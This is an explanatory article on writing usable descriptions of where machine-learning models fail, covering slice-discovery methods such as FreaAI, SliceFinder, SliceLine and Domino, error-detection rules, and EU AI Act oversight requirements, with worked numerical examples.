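# Describing where an AI model fails so that overseers can act on it

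## What a failure description is and what makes it usable

A failure description is a readable statement of a kind of input on which a machine-learning model makes mistakes more often than usual, such as "The model misses stop signs in snow." Engineers and researchers write these descriptions for an overseer, the person or team that decides when to use a model's output, when to check it and when to reject it. Developers usually report a model's performance as an average, and a good average can hide a group of inputs on which the model does badly.

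The stop-sign example comes from *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), in which a hypothetical engineer evaluates a new object detector for a self-driving car on dash-cam photos from field tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector finds 97% of all stop signs, that 2% of the signs stand in snow, and that it misses half of those. The snowy misses lower its average by only one percentage point. An overseer who sees only the 97% cannot tell this detector from one whose misses are spread evenly across all weather, even though this one would miss far more signs in a town with four months of snow.

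An overseer who knows only the average can either accept the detector or reject it. Knowing that the detector does worse in snow gives the overseer more specific options. The company can delay the roll-out in areas that get snow, or send test cars there to collect more photos for training. It can also defer, which means sending a case to a person or another system instead of using the model's output. Deferring to a person would work for a model that catalogues road signs from stored photos, but not for one that is steering a car, because nobody could answer in time.

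Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, did something similar in 2026. According to a recall report from NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted its service at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, and four days later its safety board decided to issue a recall. Waymo did not have to stop the whole service, because it could say roughly where and when the problem would occur.

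### The four parts

A usable failure description has a condition, a test for whether an input meets it, the error rate (with its uncertainty) on inputs that do, and an action to take. "The model is bad in snow" is a start, but an overseer cannot yet do much with it.

The condition names the kind of input. For records in a table, it can be a rule about recorded features that a computer can check for any case, such as "age 60 or over and income missing". The cases that satisfy the rule form a slice, a subset of the data whose members share some property. For photos and text, the condition is usually a phrase. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) gives "linear equations in one variable" as a condition for a large language model (LLM), and "complex problem solving" as an example of a bad one. The second phrase may cover many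 of the model's errors, but it also covers many problems that the model solves, so a user who avoided all complex problems would get little out of the model.

A membership test is the procedure for deciding whether a new case fits a description. If the description is a rule over recorded features, the test is trivial. It also works on cases whose correct answer nobody knows yet, which is what an overseer of a running system needs. Testing membership can be the hardest part when the description is a phrase. Johnson and colleagues point out that their engineer does not know in advance which photos show snow, and that going through every photo of a stop sign by hand is slow. To check descriptions in their own study, they ranked the candidate images with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and then labelled up to 40 matching images per description by hand, following a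 written guide. They needed the guide because "snowy" could mean falling snow, snow on the ground or snow on the sign, and two people who interpret it differently will measure different error rates for the same description.

An overseer who can't reliably tell whether a case belongs to the category that fails has to act on a larger category. In June 2026, Waymo recalled up to 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA, the planned remedy is a software update that lets the vehicles detect and avoid these zones. In the meantime, Waymo restricted freeway driving, though closed construction zones are only a small part of it.

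The region error rate is the share of the cases fitting a description that the model gets wrong. Somebody has to measure it, because a plausible description can be false. For example, *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that one system missed 0.52% of signs in clear conditions, 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. The paper attributes this to speed. Cars go slower in bad weather, so each sign stays in view for more video frames and the tracking software has more chances to register it. An overseer who had kept this system out of the snow without measuring would have kept it out of conditions where it missed fewer signs than usual. Bad weather does hurt other systems. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports seriously delayed detection of a stop sign under heavy cloud, moderate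 rain and fog, a low sun and partial obstruction. So a failure description holds for one model in one kind of use, and nobody should apply it to another without measuring again.

A description of a failure needs a standard for how much worse than usual the model must perform. Johnson and colleagues subtract the model's accuracy on the group from its accuracy on all images of the same class, and call a description correct only if the gap exceeds a threshold, for instance 20 percentage points. The overseer also needs to know how certain the figure is. One way to show this is to mark the cases where the result is still unclear. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) maps combinations of weather conditions against a performance requirement. It marks a combination as ambiguous if nobody has measured it and its 90% interval, the range that should contain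 the true value with 90% probability, includes values both above and below the requirement. In one trial with fog, low light and ground snow, 67 measurements left 59 of 729 combinations ambiguous, and the map contained 6 false passes and 3 false alarms.

The last element is the action to take, and Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues (2023) list three options in *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors*. Developers can study the flagged cases to improve the model, a person can judge each new case that fits the description, or the system can replace the model's output with a fixed default. Stringham and colleagues turn the condition into advice for users, such as "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable". The choice should depend on the error rate. An error rate of one third among the cases that fit may justify a second look but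 perhaps not a ban, since the model is still right in the other two thirds. Acting on a false description can also do harm. Johnson and colleagues note that if the detector in fact copes well with snow, the company's extra work on snow takes effort away from real problems and may even make the model worse on other groups.

### Confidence scores and explanations of single predictions

Many models attach a confidence score to each output, and it often makes sense for an overseer to review every case below some cut-off. The cut-off provides a membership test (is the score below 0.3?), and anyone with labelled data can measure the error rate of the cases it selects. But it doesn't describe those cases in terms that mean something to a person. Ackerman and colleagues give the example that knowing 10% of cases have a confidence of 0.3 or less helps to select those cases, but not to understand what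 they have in common. A company can't use the cut-off to decide in which regions to delay a roll-out or what to send a test car to photograph. Some models also don't provide a confidence score, and the scores don't always track the model's errors. A rule like "age 60 or over" can be applied without any information from inside the model.

Explanations of single predictions also differ from failure descriptions, because each covers only one input. A heat map of the pixels that most influenced one output may show that the detector relied on a snowbank instead of the sign in that photo, but it doesn't show whether the detector makes the same mistake on other snowy photos, or how often. An engineer who looks at fifty such maps may suspect a pattern, but must then put it into words and measure it like any other description.

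### The basic measures, on 1,000 cases

Four quantities recur in work on failure descriptions. Suppose a model makes E errors on a dataset of N cases. A description fits n of those cases, and the model gets e of those n wrong.

- The region error rate is e / n.
- Error coverage is e / E, the share of all the model's errors that fall under the description.
- The review budget is the largest share of cases that the overseer is willing to flag for other treatment, so n / N must not exceed it. Ackerman and colleagues suggest 10% as an example of a manageable limit.
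- The error ratio is e / (n − e), wrong cases divided by right ones.

The error ratio contains the same information as the region error rate but is easy to misread. A ratio of 0.5 means one wrong case for every two right ones, so the model errs on one case in three, not one in two. Stringham and colleagues use the ratio in their study and count a group as worth teaching to users if its ratio is 0.5 or higher.

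Ackerman and colleagues illustrate the measures with a toy dataset of 1,000 cases and 50 errors, an overall error rate of 5%. They compare what a method might flag under budgets of 5% and 10%. The table adds the error ratios and intervals, calculated from the same counts.

| | Narrow rule (budget 5%) | Wider rule (budget 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 37 | 99 |
| Errors among them | 13 | 21 |
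| Region error rate | 35.1% | 21.2% |
| 95% interval for that rate | 22% to 51% | 14% to 30% |
| Error ratio | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Error coverage | 26% | 42% |
| Error rate in the remaining cases | 3.8% | 3.2% |

Both rules do much better than chance. A random 37 cases would contain about two errors and a random 99 about five. Which rule is better depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm a missed error does. With the narrow rule, a reviewer reads just under three cases for every error found, and with the wider rule nearly five. Ackerman and colleagues' procedure extends a narrower rule into a wider one, so the added cases can be assessed separately. The wider rule adds 62 cases and finds 8 more errors, which is an error rate of 13% in the added cases, or almost eight readings per error. A bank checking small loans might stop at the narrow rule, but a hospital probably should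 not.

Ranking rules by a summary score makes this choice implicitly. Ackerman and colleagues use the harmonic mean of region error rate and error coverage, an average that is high only when both are high. It is 0.299 for the narrow rule and 0.282 for the wider one, which slightly favors the narrow rule, but this result depends on weighting the two measures equally. The cut-off of 0.5 on the error ratio would also keep the narrow rule and drop the wider one, which covers eight more errors. Stringham and colleagues say that even a ratio of 0.33 may deserve a warning in medical diagnosis, and they do not present 0.5 as a general standard. They recommend either agreeing on the threshold with the people affected or reporting results over a range of thresholds.

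The bottom row of the table matters most to an overseer. Even if reviewers catch and correct every error among the flagged cases, 29 of the 50 errors still get through under the wider rule because they lie outside it. The error rate among unflagged cases is 3.2%, which is better than the 5% for the whole dataset but not low enough to treat an unflagged case as safe. A description can be correct and have a high region error rate, yet still miss most of the errors.

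The intervals come from a standard formula (Wilson's) and are wide because the counts are small. Thirteen errors in 37 cases are compatible with a true error rate from about one in five to one in two. Even the lower end is far above 5%, so the narrow rule would count as a real weak spot if somebody had fixed it before counting the errors. Usually, though, an algorithm tries many rules on the same cases and keeps the ones that look worst for the model. Some of those rules are kept by luck, which the interval does not account for. On four public datasets, Ackerman and colleagues found that their rules performed significantly better on the data used to build them than on fresh data.

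A usable description therefore needs two further properties, fidelity and stability, which have to be tested separately. Fidelity means that new cases that fit the description show the raised error rate it states. Stability means that the same method gives similar descriptions when the data sample, the random seed or the reader changes. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, different people often wrote different descriptions after looking at the same group of photos.

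### Who asks for such descriptions

European law will require something close to them, though not yet. Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems, which include software for scoring job applicants and borrowers. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, monitor its operation, and disregard or override its output. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August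 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, with exceptions that include road vehicles, so the stop-sign detector would not fall under them directly. The lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Even with standards, compliance will be difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess requirements such as effective human oversight, which depends partly on whether overseers properly understand what the system can and cannot do. Article 13 requires providers to state the circumstances that affect accuracy,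 but it does not explicitly require a membership test or error coverage, so a provider could write "performance may be reduced in snow" and leave the overseer to work out the rest.

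## Finding error-prone groups with rules over recorded features

Developers can find where a model fails by training a second, much simpler model to predict its mistakes. They run the original model on test cases whose correct answers they know, then add a column to the table of test cases that marks each output as right or wrong. A learning algorithm searches the other columns for conditions that predict wrong outputs. If the algorithm can only produce short conditions, such as "age 60 or over and income missing", people can read what it finds and check whether any given case belongs to the group. This method works on any model because it needs only the inputs, the outputs and the correct answers.

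The search is hard because there are so many possible conditions. A table with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples of features, and an algorithm can split each feature at many values. In *FreaAI*, Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021) tried to shorten the search by grouping similar cases first and then looking for groups with low accuracy. This worked well for finding weak groups, but they could not easily tell a user which features accounted for the low accuracy. They therefore searched over the conditions directly, as most researchers in this field do.

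### How FreaAI builds its list

FreaAI is IBM software that searches tables of data for weak slices. The 2023 paper on attention rules by Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues, the source of the 1,000-case example in the previous section, uses slices found by FreaAI. The procedure has five steps.

1. Mark each test case as right or wrong.
2. List every combination of one, two or three features.
3. For each combination, train a decision tree to predict the mark from those features alone. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes/no questions, such as "is age at least 60?", so each of its end points (leaves) corresponds to a rule.
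4. Keep the leaves that contain enough cases and on which the model's accuracy is well below its average.
5. Of these, keep only the leaves that pass a significance test at p < 0.01.

A tree that predicts errors poorly overall may still have one leaf in which errors are concentrated, and FreaAI keeps that leaf and discards the rest. The limit of three features comes from experience in software testing, where most faults involve only a few variables. Longer combinations also leave too few cases in each leaf.

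By default, a slice's accuracy must be 4% below the lower end of the confidence interval for the whole test set. The 2021 paper gives the minimum slice size as 0.5% of the model's errors or two cases, whichever is larger, although the smallest slices in its results are more consistent with a minimum of 5%.

The significance test compares the slice with a random draw. Suppose the test set has N cases, of which the model gets K right, and the slice has n cases, of which it gets k right. For a random draw of n cases without replacement, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of exactly x right answers as C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Adding up the probabilities from x = 0 to x = k gives the p-value, the chance that a random draw would do at least as badly as the slice. In Ackerman and colleagues' example from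 German credit data, the model gets 230 of 300 cases right (77%) but only 14 of 21 (67%) in one slice. A random draw of 21 would contain about 16 right answers on average, and roughly one draw in five would contain 14 or fewer (p ≈ 0.19), so FreaAI drops the slice. Even at the looser threshold of p < 0.05, it would have kept the slice only if the model had got 12 or fewer cases right.

The p-value measures how surprising a slice's accuracy is, not how low it is. One model predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, and its overall accuracy is 85.2%. FreaAI found that accuracy was 68.8% for the 122 people with capital gains between 3,942 and 4,934, and 79.7% for the 8,538 people aged 33 to 64. The age slice has a far smaller p-value (about 10⁻¹¹³, against about 4 in a million) because it is so much larger. It contains about 80% of the errors but also 58% of the test set,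 so an overseer could hardly send everyone in it to a human reviewer.

Some of the slices are also harder to understand than they look. One covers people who work 40 to 43 hours a week and belong to "workclass 5", a code that readers have to look up.

### Choosing a few slices within a review budget

When identifying the genus of frogs from their calls, the original model got about 71 of 2,159 test cases wrong. FreaAI's decision trees found 1,006 slices defined by one or two features, even at p < 0.01. Most of these slices must describe the same few errors.

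In their 2023 paper, Ackerman and colleagues explain why nobody can use such a list directly. It may contain several thousand slices that together often cover a large part of the dataset, so flagging every case that fits any of them would exceed the review budget. A person can understand each slice, but a statement that joins thousands of them with "or" is too long to serve as a description.

The preferred solution treats the choice as a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to cover as many items as possible with a few overlapping sets. It uses a greedy procedure, which takes the best option at each step without looking ahead. Each step adds the slice with the highest ratio of new errors to new right answers, where "new" means not covered by the slices already chosen. The procedure stops when the next slice would exceed the budget.

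Suppose a lender tests a model on 2,000 loan applications and finds 100 errors. The review budget is 10%, or 200 applications. FreaAI has produced four slices (all numbers are invented):

- A: age 60 or over and income missing (60 cases, 30 errors)
- B: income missing (150 cases, 48 errors)
- C: age 60 or over and loan above $20,000 (50 cases, 24 errors)
- D: self-employed and less than two years at the address (70 cases, 21 errors)

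Every case in slice A is also in slice B. C shares 30 cases with A, including 20 of the errors. D shares 20 cases with B, including 8 errors, and no cases with A or C. The table lists the new errors and new right answers at each step.

| Slice | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **30 : 30 = 1.00** | chosen | chosen |
| B | 48 : 102 = 0.47 | 18 : 72 = 0.25 | 10 : 60 = 0.17 |
| C | 24 : 26 = 0.92 | 4 : 16 = 0.25 | **4 : 16 = 0.25** |
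| D | 21 : 49 = 0.43 | **21 : 49 = 0.43** | chosen |

At first C looks almost as good as A. But once A is chosen, C adds only four new errors, and D, which had the lowest ratio at the start, becomes the best choice. The third step adds C. B would then add 70 cases and bring the total to 220, so the procedure stops at 150 cases with 55 errors. The region error rate is 37% and the error coverage is 55%. If the lender had taken the slices in order of their step 1 ratios, it would have chosen A, C and B, which cover 170 cases but only 52 errors.

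The lender now has three short rules joined by "or", which a loan officer can remember. The procedure doesn't guarantee the best possible set, because an early choice may block a better combination later. Still, Ackerman and colleagues preferred it in a comparison of several ways to choose the cases.

### Other ways to search

A search algorithm has to balance the size of a slice against its error rate, and researchers have done this in quite different ways.

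Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, put simplicity first. Their system, SliceFinder, looks for slices on which the model's average loss is higher than on the rest of the data. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the correct answer. SliceFinder measures the gap as an effect size,

effect size = √2 × (loss in slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere),

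so an effect size of 1 means that the two groups differ by about one standard deviation. The user sets a minimum effect size, and a slice must also pass a t-test, with a correction for the number of slices tried. SliceFinder then lists the slices with the fewest conditions first, then the larger ones, and only then those with the larger effect. On census data, the loss was 0.41 for the 20,000 men (effect size 0.28) and 0.56 for the 400 people with a doctorate (effect size 0.33). Both slices have one condition, so a user who set the minimum at 0.25 would see the men first, even though the model does worse on people with a doctorate. A high loss can also come from right answers that the model was unsure of. An overseer would still have to count the errors to get a region error rate.

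SliceFinder leaves out a longer rule if a shorter version of it already qualifies. In the loan example, "income missing" might qualify on its own, and then "age 60 or over and income missing" would disappear from the list, although its error rate is 50% instead of 32%. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this requirement can hide the most interesting slices. They replace the ordering with a single score:

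score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all cases / cases in slice − 1)

The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. The weight α sets the balance between them and can change which slice ranks higher. With α = 0.95, "age 60 or over and income missing" scores 6.9 and "income missing" scores 4.5, but with α = 0.8 they score 0.7 and 1.9. With α = 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balanced, no slice can score above zero, because the score is then half of (all cases / cases in slice) × (error coverage − 1), and error coverage is never more than 1. Their speed tests use α = 0.95.

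SliceLine's main strength is that it finds the true top slices under its score, whereas SliceFinder relies on shortcuts. This works because adding a condition to a rule never increases the number of cases or errors it covers. The program can therefore use the counts for a short rule to calculate the highest score that any longer version could reach. If that score is too low for the top list, the program skips all the longer versions without looking at the data. A search of rules with up to six conditions on an advertising dataset with 192 million rows took under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. For some other datasets, the search had to stop at three or four conditions because strongly correlated features left too many large slices to check. SliceLine scores each slice separately, so its top slices can overlap heavily. With α = 0.95, it would rank the four loan slices A, C, B, D, the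 order that did worse than set cover.

Other researchers try to learn the whole set of rules together. Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021) developed such a method in *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction* and used it on models at Facebook. It keeps a few promising partial rules at a time, extends each one, and weighs precision (the region error rate), recall (error coverage) and length. According to a later paper by Eberlein, Cito and Grunske, the rules showed that long crash reports from iPhones and iPads were a major source of errors in a model called Bug2Commit, and engineers reduced the errors by giving the model more features.

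This search is slow because it considers every feature. Eberlein, Cito and Grunske (2025), in *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, first train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the errors, and keep only the three features that help it most. They then grow a single decision tree that tests at most two conditions per case, take its best rule and remove the cases that rule covers. They repeat this until the rules cover 60% of the errors. On data about conflicts between code changes in Python projects, this method took under two seconds instead of 37 minutes. The region error rate rose from 19% to 34% and the error coverage from 44% to 62%. Across 11 datasets, the typical region error rate on held-out data ranged from 20% to 58%, and the error coverage from 62% to 85%.

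A report on such rules should always include the overall error rate or the share of cases flagged, because these two numbers are not enough to judge a rule. Models for the Python data are right about 95% of the time, so a rule that covers 62% of the errors at a region error rate of 34% flags roughly 9% of the code changes, which makes it useful. For hotel bookings, Eberlein and colleagues report a rule that selects bookings made between 8 and 228 days ahead, with 85% error coverage and a region error rate of 20%. This rule would flag three quarters of all bookings and be almost worthless if the model got 18% of them wrong, but it would flag about a fifth and be quite good if the model got 5% wrong.

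Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, aimed for a high region error rate and accepted low coverage. They studied two question-answering models, one of which answers questions about images. As features, they recorded the words in each question, the words' broader categories ("edible fruit" for "lemon"), and the objects that another model detected in the image. They then ran SkopeRules, a library for learning rules, with a minimum error rate of 60%, removed the errors that the learned rules covered, chose new features and ran it again, up to 50 times. Finally, they dropped every rule whose error rate fell below 60% on a held-out tenth of the data.

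For the model that answers questions about images, 404 rules covered 14.1% of the errors. For the model that answers common-sense questions in text, 81 rules covered 60.8%. A typical rule is that the image model gets 82.7% of questions wrong when they start with "what" and contain the word "letter", because it can't read text in images. This rule covers only 0.4% of the cases, but together the rules on letters, web addresses and road signs point to a weakness that a developer can fix.

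Some rules in Gao and colleagues' results, such as those on "where" questions, mostly reflect a problem with the marking. For example, the model answered "field" when the expected answer was "soccer field", and the scoring counted this as an error. A rule learner can't distinguish these marking errors from real mistakes by the model. Other rules use words from the correct answer, such as the name of an American state. These may help developers, but an overseer can't apply them to a new question because the correct answer isn't known yet.

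So far, each case has been a row with a fixed set of columns. An image doesn't fit easily into one row, because it may contain any number of objects, each with its own attributes. Inductive logic programming avoids this problem by learning logical rules from lists of facts. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera describe each image as a scene graph, which lists its objects with attributes such as shape, color and material. Images that the model got wrong are positive examples, and the rest are negative. The program looks for a rule that holds for every positive example and no negative one, though some systems tolerate exceptions. In one test case, the researchers made utility bikes, which look much like mountain bikes, rare in the training images. They tried three inductive logic programming systems, then used the learned rules to choose additional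 training images, and the model's errors fell considerably.

| Method | What it looks for | Output | Allows for overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreaAI alone | Leaves with low accuracy and p < 0.01 | Up to thousands of slices | No |
| FreaAI with set cover | New errors per new right answer, within a budget | A few slices joined by "or" | Yes |
| SliceFinder | Short rules, then large slices, above a minimum effect size | A ranked list | Only drops longer versions of a rule |
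| SliceLine | Highest weighted score of error rate and size | The exact top slices | No |
| Rule induction (Cito and colleagues) | Balance of region error rate, coverage and length | A rule set | Yes |
| Repeated SkopeRules | Region error rate of at least 60% | Many narrow rules | Yes, removes covered errors |
| Inductive logic programming | Rules that fit the wrong cases and exclude the right ones | Logical rules about objects | Yes, learns the rules together |

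Set cover is probably the best fit for an overseer with a fixed number of reviewers, because the budget is part of the search. SliceLine makes more sense for a developer who wants to be sure that the search hasn't missed any large weak slice.

### Rules for each answer the model gives

The methods above mostly describe inputs. But the same input feature can be harmless with one output and a clear warning with another. A GPS track with a speed of 100 km/h is normal if a model has labelled it "train" and almost certainly an error if the label is "walk". Error detection rules therefore include the model's answer in the condition. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, learn one such rule for each class:

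error ← the model predicts class i, and condition 1 or condition 2 or … holds

*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) illustrates such a rule with a model that gives each car several labels. If the model labels a car both "Toyota" and "US", the labels contradict each other, and the rule treats "Toyota" as an error. People list candidate conditions, and an algorithm selects those associated with errors.

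The algorithm selects conditions using the model's precision and recall for each class. Precision is the share of the model's "Toyota" labels that are right, and recall is the share of actual Toyotas that it labels "Toyota". Withdrawing labels can raise precision but never recall, since any correct label that the rule withdraws is lost. The user therefore sets a cap, ε, on the loss of recall. The algorithm starts with no conditions. At each step, it adds the condition that most increases the number of errors caught while keeping the loss of recall within ε. It stops when no remaining condition would keep the loss within that cap.

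Suppose a test set contains 200 Toyotas. The model labels 200 cars "Toyota" and is right about 160 of them, so precision and recall are both 80%. With ε = 5 percentage points, the rule may withdraw at most 10 correct labels. The condition "also labelled US" holds for 30 of the cars labelled "Toyota", and 24 of those 30 "Toyota" labels are wrong. Adding a second condition, "estimated length outside the range of Toyota models", withdraws 8 more wrong labels and 4 more correct ones.

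| | No rule | First condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toyota" labels kept | 200 | 170 | 158 |
| Correct labels among them | 160 | 154 | 150 |
| Precision | 80% | 90.6% | 94.9% |
| Recall | 80% | 77% | 75% |

The cap is now used up. This greedy search can make a mistake that set cover avoids, because at each step it counts only the errors caught and ignores how many correct labels are withdrawn, as long as the total stays within the cap. If a third condition caught 25 errors and withdrew 10 correct labels, the algorithm would choose it first, use up the cap, and probably catch 25 errors in total instead of 32.

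Shakarian and colleagues prove exactly when a condition helps. If it holds for a share s of the model's "Toyota" labels, then

gain in precision = s / (1 − s) × (error rate when the condition holds − usual error rate for the label)

For the first condition, this is 0.15 / 0.85 × (0.80 − 0.20), or 10.6 percentage points, which agrees with the table. The first factor is always positive, so precision rises if and only if the model errs more often under the condition than it does on average when it gives this label. The loss of recall is exactly s × (share of correct labels under the condition) × recall / precision, which here is 0.15 × 0.20 × 1, or 3 percentage points.

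The result means that an overseer can't take a warning sign that works for one label and apply it to all the others. For example, a condition under which 30% of the labels are wrong helps a class with 80% precision but harms one with 60%. The proof doesn't assume statistical independence, so the result holds however the features are correlated. But it concerns true probabilities, and an estimate based on only 30 cars that meet the condition may be off.

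Correcting an error is harder than detecting it. Suppose the model's "Dodge" labels are right 80% of the time, and half of the 30 flagged cars are Dodges. Dodge may well be the best guess for these cars, but relabelling them all as "Dodge" would lower that label's precision, because only half of the new labels would be right. Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling can raise the new label's precision only if the flagged cases belong to that class more often than the model's existing labels for it are correct. It is often better to mark the flagged cases "unknown" and let a person decide.

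Xi and colleagues tested rules for finding errors in three neural networks that classify GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, car or train. Some rule conditions checked whether the speed was above the maximum for the class in the training data, and others used the output of a separate yes/no model for each class. For the strongest earlier network, 99.6% of the labels that the rules flagged were wrong, and the rules caught 78% of all errors. For the other two networks, the rules caught 94% and 98% of errors, with a similar share of correct flags. But when the researchers also used rules to relabel tracks, overall accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 76.0% for the first network and stayed at 75.5% for one of the others.

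The rules helped more when the researchers removed walking and driving from the training data, so that the networks were tested on kinds of movement they hadn't been trained on. Accuracy then improved by 6% to 9%, depending on the network, mainly because the rules withdrew wrong labels. This is encouraging for systems used in unfamiliar places. But while a condition like "labelled as walking but too fast" describes the failure, one like "labelled as a bus, but the separate bus model disagrees" gives a person good reason to check the track without describing what is unusual about it.

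### Error rules for mathematics by language models

A language model that writes equations doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes, so *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) drops the predicted class from the rule and keeps the conditions. Phi-3 Mini, a small model from 2024, turned word problems into equations, and a separate program solved them. Some candidate conditions described how complex the equations were, for example "the number of equations is 4 or 5". Others measured how much the answers varied when the model attempted the same problem ten times. The algorithm used a tenth of the data to learn which conditions mattered. When a rule fired, a larger model received the problem and a sentence explaining what looked wrong, such as too many equations.

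| | Algebra problems (DRAW-1K) | School problems (GSM-8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone, one attempt | 75.2% | 52.2% |
| Phi-3, majority vote over ten attempts, solvable answers only | 81.9% | 61.7% |
| Phi-3 with error rules, GPT-4o corrects flagged answers | 85.7% | 74.4% |
| Share of problems sent to GPT-4o | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-4o revises every answer (a method called CRITIC) | 91.4% | 83.8% |

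The rules achieve about two thirds of the possible gain on the algebra problems with about a third of the calls to the larger model. But part of this gain needs no rules, because the rules on variation already require ten attempts at each problem, and a majority vote over ten attempts reaches 81.9%. Sending 36% of the algebra problems to GPT-4o adds only four percentage points over majority voting, while the same approach adds almost 13 on the school problems. Newer models would do far better on both sets, so the results matter mainly as evidence that simple, readable conditions can identify many of a language model's errors.

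### What nobody recorded

All of these methods can only build rules from features that somebody has recorded. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that FreaAI finds only problems for which data exists, and advise developers to add features by hand to find the others. If the table of test photos has no column for the weather, no search will produce the rule "stop sign in snow". It may instead find a stand-in, such as "bright photo with low contrast", which would also flag fog and miss snow at night. Similarly, a lender that doesn't record whether applicants speak the language of the form can't discover that its model fails on those who don't.

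Overseers must also understand what the recorded features mean. One of Eberlein and colleagues' datasets describes emails by numerical features labelled f1 to f99, whose meaning is unknown. Their method found rules that covered 84% of a spam filter's errors, using mainly features 92, 50 and 56. A computer can check whether an email matches these rules, but an overseer can't tell from them what kinds of email to worry about.

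Error detection rules are limited by their list of candidate conditions. Yang and colleagues note that an expert has to write this list, which is harder for difficult or vaguely defined tasks. The conditions may also depend on information that is missing in a new place. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that checks whether a detected pedestrian is standing on the street. The rule needs a map of which pixels show the street, which is unavailable for an unfamiliar scene.

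They replaced the handwritten conditions with a score learned from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each detected object so that similar objects lie close together. Objects far from the typical examples of their class tend to get a higher score. On simulated aerial images in 15 mixes of weather, the resulting rules performed almost exactly as well as the handwritten ones, and nobody had to think of possible causes of error. But the only condition left in these rules is that the estimated probability of an error exceeds a threshold, so they select cases for review without describing them, as a confidence score does.

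## Finding and describing error-prone groups in images and text

A folder of photos has no recorded features for a rule to use. Each file stores pixel colors, and no single pixel records whether the photo shows snow. Text has the same problem, since an exam question that needs arithmetic rarely contains the word "arithmetic". A search for error-prone groups in such data has to find the property that each group's members share, as well as the errors.

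Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. Some models for detecting collapsed lungs learned to look for the tube, so they often miss the condition in patients without one, who may not have been treated yet. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the records may not include whether a drain is visible, so filtering them may not find these patients.

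A group is worth reporting only if the model does badly on it and its members share something a person can name. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A random handful of the model's mistakes has an error rate of 100% but no common theme, and the model may do well on a folder of sunset photos, even though they share a theme.

### Domino and PlaneSpot

Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, first turns every image into an embedding, a list of numbers. It uses CLIP for ordinary photos. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give a picture and a sentence that fits it similar embeddings. CLIP represents X-rays poorly, so the researchers trained a similar model on 89,651 X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them.

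Domino then sorts the embeddings into clusters. An ordinary clustering program would consider only appearance, but Domino also uses each image's correct label and the model's prediction. It assumes that every cluster has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a typical mix of labels and a typical mix of predictions. For an image with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ, the likelihood is the sum over all clusters j of

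P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

and the program adjusts the clusters until the likelihood of the whole dataset is as high as it can get. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10, which looks extreme. Suppose a detector misses 80% of the stop signs in one cluster and 10% in another. A missed sign is then 8 times as likely under the first cluster, and raising this to the tenth power makes it about a billion times. But an embedding has many numbers (Domino compresses long ones to 128), and small differences between them multiply. If two clusters have the same spread, an image at the center of one and 0.57 standard deviations from the center of the other on each of 128 numbers is also about a billion times as likely under the first. With γ = 1, appearance would swamp the errors. With a much higher γ, clusters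 would collect mistakes that look nothing alike.

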